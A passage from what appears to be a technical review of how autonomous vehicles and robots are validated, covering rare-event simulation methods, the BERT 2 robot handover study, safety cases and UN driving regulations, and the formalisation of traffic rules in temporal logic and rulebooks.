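| 4 | 3.72 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.26 | 10% |
| 6 | 4.75 | 10% |

The program starts with plain runs and keeps those that pass the first level. It copies them, changes each copy slightly in a way consistent with p(x), and discards changes that put the run below the level. It then measures the share that pass the next level and repeats the process for each level after that. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six levels, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, estimating it with an error of 10% takes about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,000 altogether. In practice it takes more, because copies of the same run resemble one another.

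Splitting needs more runs than a good importance sampler, but it doesn't require choosing the form of the sampling distribution. It can also follow several groups of failures at once, as long as some surviving runs remain near each group.

### First results on a highway, a rocket and a racing game

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained to imitate drivers in traffic videos drove the five vehicles surrounding the car under test. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers that governed how they drove. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that steers mainly by laser measurements.

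| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The gain in precision is modest. At the rarest threshold, the cross-entropy estimate is as precise as one from 2.5 times as many plain runs, and at 0.20 s there is no gain. The estimate at 0.19 s is about 2.5 standard errors below the one from the large plain simulation, which may mean that the sampler produced too few dangerous events of some kinds. Finding the sampler also took 500,000 runs, more than the method saved here. For a second car, which steers by camera, 20,000 runs were enough to find a sampler that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

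Neural bridge sampling, from Sinha and colleagues, extends splitting. It replaces the hard levels with a penalty on safe runs that grows each round, and uses gradients to move runs towards failure. A neural network reshapes the space of disturbances so that successive rounds overlap, which makes the ratios between them easier to estimate. The next table shows the typical relative error of three methods given the same number of simulations, generally 50,000 to 100,000. The true failure rates come from 50 million plain runs for the rocket and the hill-climbing car, and from 2 million for the racing game.

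| System | Failures per million | Plain | Splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Small car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing game, driver A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, driver B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain simulation on the hill-climbing car, whose failures form a thin, twisted region that is hard to explore by small changes. Other researchers had proved that the car's neural network controller would succeed from every starting position in a range, provided that the car started from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random push at the start, which the proof did not cover, and it failed 16 times in a million.

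The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, yet driver A had a disastrous race more than twice as often. Comparing only their averages would have missed this difference. But the racing game has no other traffic, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a busy road.

### Naturalistic driving environments

To estimate a crash rate for real roads, testers need simulated drivers who behave like real ones, including how often they make dangerous moves. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built such traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan and called it a naturalistic driving environment. One of their two sources covers 34.9 million miles of travel. Once a second, each simulated vehicle changes lanes to the left or right or picks one of 31 levels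 of acceleration. It makes each choice as often as recorded drivers did at similar speeds and distances.

The researchers then made this traffic more dangerous with as few changes as possible. For each manoeuvre available to a nearby vehicle, a program multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. The program adds up these products for each vehicle. It then picks the manoeuvre of the vehicle with the highest total from an altered distribution that favours critical manoeuvres, while every other vehicle drives naturally. Natural behaviour can make up half of the altered distribution, which limits how large the weights can get. The program changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car, so each run's weight is a product of only a few ratios.

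In natural traffic, the safer of two simulated cars crashed about 1.6 times per ten million tests of 400 m each. In the altered traffic, it crashed in 4.6% of tests. After weighting, the rate from the altered traffic agreed with the natural rate within the precision of the test, in total and for each of five types of accident. The safer car averaged 1.54 million miles between accidents and the other averaged 513,000, compared with 479,000 for human drivers on US highways.

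In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle should make a dangerous move and which move to make. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a preliminary test because nearly all driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. So they cut the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest, which removed 99.78% of the time steps on a two-lane highway. They set the reward so that maximising it minimises the variance of the final estimate.

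The next table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of about ±30%.

| Study | Setting | Plain tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Highway, first car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Highway, second car | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
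| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Real car on an urban test track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the 400 m highway tests of 2023, the researchers ran 234 million plain tests, and the weighted crash rates matched the plain rates by type and severity. The test-track figure has no such check because running 21 million tests with a real car is impractical. The researchers also report that when the network learned from crashes it had generated, it produced more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate came out too low.

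### Autoware and a commercial truck

Later work moved from simple simulated cars to complete driving software. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and gave it perfect information about its surroundings. Over about 6,000 simulated trips, the car had 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Autoware had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles on a simulated urban test site, about 1,000 times the human rate. The drop from 2,000 times in the first study is mostly due to a change in the human rate used for comparison, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the first study and 3.00 in the second.

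Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a car this unsafe. Plain simulation would produce a hundred crashes in about 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The Autoware result shows that the method can produce a crash rate for a complete planner, but it doesn't test the method on a car that rarely crashes, where it matters most. The simulations also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

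The July 2026 study by Warner and colleagues tested a planner that rarely fails. But its collision rates for adaptive stress testing and diffusion measure how often the altered sensor errors caused a crash, not how often the truck would crash in service. To get a failure probability, testers would have to weight every collision by p(x)/q(x). The 2,000 plain runs without a collision don't narrow that probability much, since they are compatible with one failure in a thousand cut-ins or one in a billion.

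### Errors in the traffic model

Critics can object that any error in the model of disturbances also affects the estimated failure probability, and that the effect is larger for rare events. If the standard deviation of the gusts is 1.1 instead of 1, the chance of a gust exceeding 4.75 rises from one in a million to nearly eight in a million. An estimate with a sampling error of 10% could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly eight. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the modelled and real surroundings could make people overconfident in a system.

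Agreement with plain simulation shows that the weights are right, but not that the drivers are realistic, because both calculations use the same simulated traffic. In the 2021 study, Feng and colleagues used recordings from dry highways in daylight and had vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently and complete each lane change within a second. Their traffic closely matched the recorded speeds and gaps, but crashes depend on rare behaviour, which ordinary speeds and gaps barely reflect. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in how existing simulations of dangerous traffic represent behaviour, motion and the mix of situations. It proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

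Liu and colleagues made a more direct check by comparing crash rates. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times, with a similar mix of crash types. This is better evidence than matching speeds, provided that nobody tuned the simulated traffic to the same crash records. But it covers only people driving among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that ordinary traffic recordings do not show how people behave around a self-driving car.

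Advocates of estimation reply that they can recalculate the rate for a different model without running the simulator again, because changing p(x) alters the weight of each run but not its outcome. The 540 gusts drawn around 4.75 would give the rate for a standard deviation of 1.1 with an error below 10%. Engineers who know only that the standard deviation is between 1 and 1.1 can report one to eight failures in a million, or design for the higher rate.

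A comparison between systems, like a ranking of failures, can still be correct when the absolute figures are badly wrong. If the traffic model made Autoware's crash rate ten times too high, the software would still be about 100 times worse than a human driver. The comparison is less reliable for two cars of similar quality. For example, a model with too few pedestrians would favour a car that handles other vehicles well and pedestrians badly.

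O'Kelly and colleagues add that a sampler trained on an inaccurate model can still find dangerous situations worth fixing, even if its estimate of how often they occur is wrong. They see proof as complementary, because a proved component offers some evidence of safety even when traffic changes in ways the model did not predict.

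## The case for combining proof, simulation and physical tests

A proof covers every run of a simplified model of the robot, simulation covers some runs of a more detailed model, and physical tests cover a few runs of the real robot. Some researchers therefore want engineers to apply all three methods to the same requirement and compare the results. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) argue that no single method is adequate for a robot that works with people, because the robot's success can depend on both fine physical details and a long sequence of actions by robot and person.

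Engineers have more reason to trust a result when the methods agree on it. If the methods disagree by more than chance would explain, there is a mistake in a model, in one version of the requirement or in a tool, and looking for it may uncover a fault. In the Baidu Apollo study, for example, the simulated car hit a stopped vehicle although its brakes should have stopped it in time, and this mismatch pointed to the software that smooths the car's path.

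Combining methods works only if they don't share their mistakes. If two methods each miss a certain fault one time in ten, and do so independently, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if both use the same wrong figure for the brakes, they may both miss it every time. For this reason, Webster and colleagues warn against running a proof and a simulation on the same model.

Only physical tests can also include conditions nobody thought of. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a car copes with known causes of trouble but is less suited to unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be needed.

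### Handing over a table leg

Webster and colleagues tried their approach at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on BERT 2, a humanoid robot with no legs that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a part, such as a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the part and gently pulls it. The robot should let go only if its sensors register that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling.

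The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and at least 60% for a research prototype. They started with the method that needed the fewest resources, a model checker called PRISM, which calculates how likely a requirement is to hold in a model whose transitions have probabilities. In their model, the person always behaved correctly and each of the three sensors was right 95% of the time, a figure the researchers guessed. The robot kept taking readings until all three sensors were right at once, or gave up after 100 seconds. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%.

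The rate was so high because the robot could try again. When all three sensors take a reading together, at least one is wrong about 14% of the time, but the chance of that happening six times in a row is about eight in a million.

The researchers next ran the robot's actual control code in a simulator with realistic physics. In early runs, the part fell out of the robot's hand, which they hadn't considered. Their monitor would have missed this because it started checking only after the sensors had given the right readings. They changed it to start when the robot grasped the part. Of 100 simulated handovers, 80 then succeeded.

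The robot never dropped a part in the model checker's analysis, but it dropped about one in five in simulation. To find out which result was closer to reality, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the part 100 times, and it dropped the part three times.

They waited until then to bring in ten volunteers, eight of whom had experience with robots. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then did ten more that counted. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the part twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times and lost track of the part's position three times.

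### Revising the models

The researchers then revised both models to match what they had seen. In the simulator, they replaced default values for weights, materials and the strength of the robot's joints with realistic ones. They also lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 and made the tracking system misplace the part in 3.1% of readings.

The formal model needed a different kind of correction. Replacing the guessed sensor error rates with those from the trials left its success rate at almost 100%. The trial figures gave the share of handovers in which a sensor failed, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot try again. A person who pulls too gently may well go on pulling too gently, so more readings don't necessarily help. Once the researchers allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. They then added dropped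 parts and a software crash that had turned up in the new simulations. The result is close to a simple product:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The four numbers are the chances that the robot registers the pull, keeps track of the part, holds on to it and doesn't crash.

| | Model checking | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 100.0% | 80% of 100 | 88% of 100 |
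| After revision | 88.0% | 87.8% of 500 | 88% (not repeated) |

All three methods now agreed that the robot met the 60% requirement and failed the 95% one.

### How much the agreement is worth

The obvious criticism is that the researchers fitted two of the methods to the third. Three of the four numbers in the product come from the trials with people, so the product was unlikely to be far from 88%. The simulator's result was less constrained, but the researchers had adjusted the strength of the pull by trial and error until the failure rate was about right. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match in the overall success rate makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is. It missed the pull in 6.5% of handovers, compared with 7.1% in the trials, and lost the part's position in 4.2%, compared with 3.1%. These differences partly cancel out in the total.

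The researchers could have tested the simulator more strictly by tuning it on the first five volunteers, who succeeded in 43 of 50 handovers, and checking whether it predicted the results of the last five, who succeeded in 45 of 50. With 50 handovers in each group, this would have caught only large errors.

Webster and colleagues give the combined result as 87.9% ± 0.1%, which also overstates its precision. The 0.1 is the spread between the three methods after tuning. If the 100 trials with people are independent, they are compatible with a true success rate between about 80% and 93%. Both verdicts hold across this range, but they depend on the trials and apply only to trained people who are trying to cooperate.

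Webster and colleagues concede that the physical trials alone would have given a similar success rate. The other methods were more useful for finding particular problems. In one of the 500 later simulations, the control code crashed because it couldn't connect to the software that plans the arm's movements, and nobody had written code to handle that error. If this happens in 0.2% of handovers, 100 physical trials have about an 82% chance of missing it. The crash may never happen on the real robot, since the simulation itself could have overloaded the computer. To be cautious, the researchers kept it in the formal model.

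The methods may not need to agree. Webster and colleagues point out that if three methods put a robot's reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, all of them support the claim that it is at least 92%. By the same reasoning, the first BERT 2 results of 100%, 80% and 88% support a figure of at least 80%, which would have settled the 60% requirement without any tuning. But taking the lowest figure doesn't protect against a mistake that all the methods share.

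### Requirements that nobody really tested

The researchers also checked seven other requirements, and some methods covered requirements that others missed. One rule limits the robot's hand to 250 mm/s within 10 cm of a person. PRISM couldn't check this because the model contained no distances or speeds. The simulations never tested it either, because the simulated person and robot never came that close. In the trials with people, the monitor could check the rule in 90 handovers, and the robot obeyed it in all of them.

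None of the three methods fully checked the rule that the robot must not hand over the part if the person isn't ready. In the trials, every volunteer was ready every time. The simulations recorded 53 cases of a person not being ready, with no violations, but the monitor used the robot's own sensors to determine readiness. Those 53 cases match the 32 missed pulls and 21 lost positions, so the people were evidently ready and the robot misjudged them.

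PRISM found that the rule held with a probability of 1, but in the model the sensors never registered an unready person as ready. The researchers had set that error rate to zero because no such error occurred in the trials, where no unready person had taken part. All three methods therefore missed this error, which is the most dangerous case. A few trials in which volunteers deliberately looked away or let go would have been a good start on testing for it.

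Webster and colleagues recorded how often the tests triggered each requirement, a practice from coverage-driven verification that makes such gaps visible. They also acknowledge that their approach takes more work, because engineers have to build and maintain several models instead of one. The main burden was people's time rather than computing time. A simulated handover took about 69 seconds on a laptop, and PRISM checked the success rate in under a second once it had built the model.

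### Safety cases

Engineers can use a safety case to show how proofs, simulations and physical tests fit together. A safety case splits the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The US standard UL 4600 covers the evaluation of autonomous products, and MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) cites it in discussing how simulation can contribute to a safety case for a self-driving car.

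Suppose the makers of the car in the braking example claim that, at 15 m/s, it never hits a pedestrian who steps out at least 36 m ahead and stands still. Their safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A car that brakes within 0.8 s, at 5 m/s² or more, stops within 34.5 m | Proof |
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² on every road surface in the operational design domain | Track tests on wet and dry surfaces, with worn tyres |
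| The software starts braking within 0.8 s of the pedestrian appearing | Simulations with varied light, clothing and traffic, some repeated on a track |
| The car doesn't drive on surfaces outside that domain, such as ice | Road trials and reports from cars in service |

If any of these claims is false, the main claim loses its support. For example, a car in service might brake at only 4 m/s² on wet leaves. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to that road, where the car could need 40.1 m to stop. The makers could exclude such roads from the operational design domain, or limit the car to 14 m/s on them, which would reduce the worst-case stopping distance to 35.7 m. The safety case records which claims depend on the brakes, so the makers can tell what else to check.

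The table leaves out the reasons for trusting the evidence. Webster and colleagues mention a proposal to set these out in a separate confidence argument. For the third claim, that argument might include a comparison of the car's reaction times in simulation and on the track. For BERT 2, it would have to include the fact that the researchers tuned the simulator to the trials.

A safety case can also become a justification for a decision the company has already made. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case risks becoming a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than in the European Union, where an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale.

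### The UN rules of 2026

Two new sets of UN rules for automated driving adopt the combined approach. They have the same technical content but different legal effects. GlobalAutoRegs records that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted on 24 June 2026 to establish one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and that three abstained. Each party then decides through its own national process whether to adopt all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

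UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring how thoroughly tests cover a car's domain, quotes the main paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The regulation requires manufacturers to test normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Assessors then check whether the "combined coverage" of simulation, track and road tests is enough to support the safety case. Foretellix interprets this to mean that a gap in one kind of test needs either a justification or evidence from another kind. Similarly, the BERT 2 trials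 supplied the evidence on hand speed that the simulations lacked.

Each kind of evidence also has its own conditions:

- **Simulation:** Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible. A late amendment, which the parties included in their June vote on the Global Technical Regulation, requires them to document what each tool is for and where its limits lie, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
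- **Track:** Assessors may run confirmatory tests of their own to check the manufacturer's results.
- **Road:** Manufacturers must test on real roads before approval. Afterwards they must monitor their cars in service, notify authorities promptly of critical events and report regularly on wider trends.

In April 2026, officials and industry were still working out guidance on confirmatory tests. The engineering association SAE proposed stating that these tests are meant to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, with an exception for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The European Commission proposed that assessors choose scenarios to suit the car's operational design domain and the claims in its safety case, and that they be allowed to run those scenarios in simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Simulated checks would cost little, but an assessor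 who used the manufacturer's own simulator would reproduce any mistakes in it. A check on a track would be better at revealing them.

The rules contain few fixed thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on audited safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets one set of rules cover robotaxis, lorries and cars with very different operational design domains. But Regulation No. 185 also has manufacturers state their own metrics and targets for coverage. A manufacturer could pick a target that its tests already meet, so assessors need the expertise and authority to reject it.

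### European, Chinese and Californian rules

Four years earlier, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set out how authorities in the European Union approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, describes it as Europe's first such framework and identifies three ways it departs from traditional vehicle approval. The regulation limits approval to a stated operational design domain, tests how the whole system behaves in scenarios instead of inspecting how each component works, and relies more on public road tests and on monitoring after the vehicle is on the market.

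China has based its national regulation on the draft Global Technical Regulation. Its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national version adds further and more detailed provisions. The United States has not yet decided what to adopt from the UN rules. A paper NHTSA submitted in October 2026 includes safety cases, verification methods and behavioural competencies among the possible chapters of future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

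The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* emphasises the role of human test drivers in keeping a car safe during the initial phase of testing on public roads. They have to watch the surroundings, how the car steers and brakes, and how the automated system responds. A test driver can prevent some of the harm from a fault that simulation missed, but intervening also hides some of the evidence. If the driver brakes before a pedestrian is in danger, engineers have to reconstruct, usually in simulation, what the car would have done alone.

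### Uncertainty that remains after approval

Eriksson criticises the European framework because authorities approve a car while questions about its behaviour remain open, then adjust both the rules and the technology as they gain experience. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public the subjects of an experiment on the road. His article concerns the EU regulation, but the UN rules also rely on monitoring after approval, so the same criticism applies to them.

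The FIA, an international motoring federation that supports the UN rules on automated driving, calls them the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). Manufacturers must demonstrate before approval that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Monitoring after approval lets authorities assess how the cars perform in real traffic (UN News, 2026), and manufacturers must use what they learn to update their list of hazards (Sidley).

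There is a good practical argument for this arrangement. Nobody can drive the billion hours estimated by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues before the first car is sold, and the BERT 2 study shows that 100 careful trials can miss a rare software crash. Some uncertainty will remain whatever the regulator does. But the argument doesn't answer Eriksson's point about the public, since pedestrians bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. It also doesn't justify leaving a question open when a few days on a test track could settle it.

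Monitoring also has to produce usable figures. Consumer Reports wants companies to report how many miles their cars drive in automated mode, because crash counts can't be converted to rates without mileage. Three crashes in a million miles would match the rate Liu and colleagues used for human drivers in Michigan, while three in 100,000 miles would be ten times that rate. Consumer Reports also wants companies to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether someone was assisting it remotely. With those details, engineers could tell which claim in the safety case had failed.

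## Can the goal be stated precisely enough to test?

Proofs, searches and failure estimates all check a robot's runs against a written requirement, so an error in the requirement affects every result. Some researchers believe engineers can write down the goals of driving and of many robot tasks well enough, partly because traffic law already defines much of what driving requires. Others believe the most important failures come from what the requirement leaves out.

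### A stop sign in temporal logic

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues from Althoff's group in Munich write in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic law is vague partly because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records its surroundings, so anyone with the recording can check its compliance much more precisely. The researchers translate German law in four steps. They collect the relevant statutes and court decisions, restate each rule in plain words that lawyers can review, define conditions that a program can evaluate, and combine the conditions into a formula.

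Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, apply these steps to stop signs. In plain words, the rule is that a car must stand still in front of the stop line for a minimum time before it enters the intersection. They set that time to three seconds and use these conditions:

| Symbol | Condition |
|---|---|
| F | The stop line is ahead of the car and less than 1 m away |
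| P | F is true now and false at the next time step, so the car is passing the line |
| S | A stop sign applies to the car's lane |
| L | A working traffic light controls the intersection |
| H | The car's speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero |

The formula is

□ ( (P ∧ S ∧ ¬L) ⇒ O □[0,3] (F ∧ H) )

The innermost part, □[0,3] (F ∧ H), means the car stands still just before the line for three seconds. O means "at some earlier moment", and ⇒ means "if, then". So whenever the car passes a stop line with a stop sign and no working traffic light, it must already have waited there for three seconds.

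A driver who waits for 2.9 seconds breaks this rule, and so does one who stops 1.2 m short of the line and then drives on. The formula would let a car run a second stop sign if it had waited properly at the first, because O covers everything since the start of the recording. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each recording contains only one intersection.

In recordings from two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. But most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign, so they couldn't break the rule. Of those that did pass it, more than 20% must have broken the rule. Many drivers rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it.

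### How recorded drivers behave on highways

In the earlier study, Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from recordings of German highways:

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not overtake on the right, with some exceptions | 99.2% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

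The safe-distance formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety but omits the allowance for acceleration during the reaction time. With the study's values, two cars that both travel at 130 km/h need a gap of only about 14 m, because the rule uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a machine. With a reaction time of one second, the gap would be about 39 m, and even more of the recorded drivers would have failed.

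*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) also found that drivers often break the rules on distance and speed, and concluded that self-driving cars need knowledge of human behaviour as well as fixed traffic rules. Maierhofer and colleagues think that a machine's faster reactions will let it obey the rules without disrupting traffic. Both could be right about different rules, since a short reaction time lets a car follow safely at a small distance but doesn't help when the car keeps to the speed limit and everyone behind it wants to go faster.

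### Vague words

Some legal terms have no natural threshold. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which researchers, a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 German rules for highway driving. They wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects clear compliance and one that detects clear violations.

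For example, if the law requires "sufficient" space, one formula might accept any gap above 50 m and the other might reject any gap below 20 m. A gap of 35 m would get no verdict, and a person would have to decide. Using two thresholds reflects the vagueness of the law better than picking a single number, but a search for counterexamples then needs a policy for the cases in between. If it ignores them, it may miss real violations, and if it reports them all, engineers may spend most of their time on borderline cases.

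### Rulebooks

Rules can also conflict. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane because a scooter rider had fallen onto the road in front of it. A monitor that checked only for lane keeping would report a counterexample, although the car did the right thing.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, propose ranking the rules. They developed the method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives a run a score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the severity of the violation. The score for hitting a person could be the kinetic energy transferred to their body. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests scoring a lane departure by the greatest distance the car reaches past the divider.

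A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x does.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that is too close to stop. Staying in the lane means hitting the cyclist, while swerving takes the car 0.8 m over a solid line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, swerving is better, however far over the line the car goes. Censi and colleagues give a similar example with an obstacle and a double solid line.

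Overtaking a cyclist who rides normally is harder to judge. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses a rulebook of 25 rules and puts the passing distance to a cyclist on the same top level as avoiding a collision. The required distance is (1.5 + 0.05v) × 1.25 metres, which is about 2.8 m at 15 m/s if v is in metres per second. A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid line might have these options:

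| Option | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 1.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line to overtake | 0 | 1.2 m | 0 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 60 s |

If clearance ranks highest, squeezing past is the worst option. The choice between the other two depends on whether the line ranks above the delay. If the rulebook leaves the line and the delay unranked, both options are acceptable. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a regulator can settle the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. They also prove that adding a ranking between two unranked rules never reverses a preference that already follows from the rulebook.

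However, a strict ranking that puts clearance above delay would make the car wait behind the cyclist for an hour rather than pass with one centimetre too little room. A weighted sum of the scores would avoid this, but then a large enough time saving could justify a dangerous pass.

The formalism also doesn't determine which ranking is right. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. A different rulebook could rank collisions by expected injuries. Censi and colleagues suggest that priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public discussion.

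### Do rulebooks agree with people?

Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules, grouped them by purpose and ranked the groups. They then compared this rulebook with people's judgments about which of two ways of driving through a situation was better, using 92 situations. The rulebook matched their judgments 80.9% of the time, which is close to the practical limit, since a typical individual agreed with the participants' collective preference only about 84% of the time.

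In one of the disagreements, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to give them more room, while most people wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When Chang and colleagues fitted a separate ranking to the human judgments for each situation, agreement rose to 86.0%. That gain shows that priorities depend on context, but not that anyone could have chosen the right ranking in advance.

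The exact wording of a rule matters too. The original rule about the correct side of the road applies to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre point, the preferred run changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the outcome in 171. Overall agreement with people fell only from 81.0% to 79.0%, so average agreement can change little even when many individual results change.

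A long list of rules also produces many counterexamples. A simple driving program broke at least one rule in 76.6% of simulated runs in ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists. Chang and colleagues separate serious failures from trivial ones by giving each broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict ranking of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. The program's average score was 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of its violations were minor.

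### Requirements met for the wrong reason

A formula can be precise and still fail to express what its author meant. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people to translate this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. Someone with a background in formal logic wrote

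◇[0,30] ( (v > 100) ⇒ □[0,20] (v > 100) )

No car can break this requirement. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the whole statement true. If the speed never drops that low, the car stays above 100 for the first 20 seconds, which also makes the statement true. A parked car therefore passes. The correct version has no "if":

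◇[0,30] □[0,20] (v > 100)

Dokhanchi and colleagues built a program that checks for such mistakes and tried it on 87 formulas from an earlier study, in which 30 people had used a graphical tool to write requirements. It found logical problems in 19 of them. The program checks only the logic, so a formula that passes may still mean something different from the original sentence.

A sound formula can also be satisfied vacuously, meaning that a run meets it only because its condition never arose. In the highway recordings, every vehicle satisfied the rule about leaving an emergency lane in congestion because the situation never occurred, so the 100% score is not evidence of what the drivers would have done in a traffic jam. The BERT 2 robot's perfect record with people who weren't ready had the same weakness.

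The stop-sign formula has a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a simulator records ten frames per second and a car drives through the stop sign at 15 m/s without stopping. It moves 1.5 m between frames, so it may be 1.2 m before the line in one frame and 0.3 m past it in the next. The line is not less than 1 m ahead in any frame, so condition P is never true and the car meets the requirement. A car that rolled through at 5 m/s would fail the requirement.

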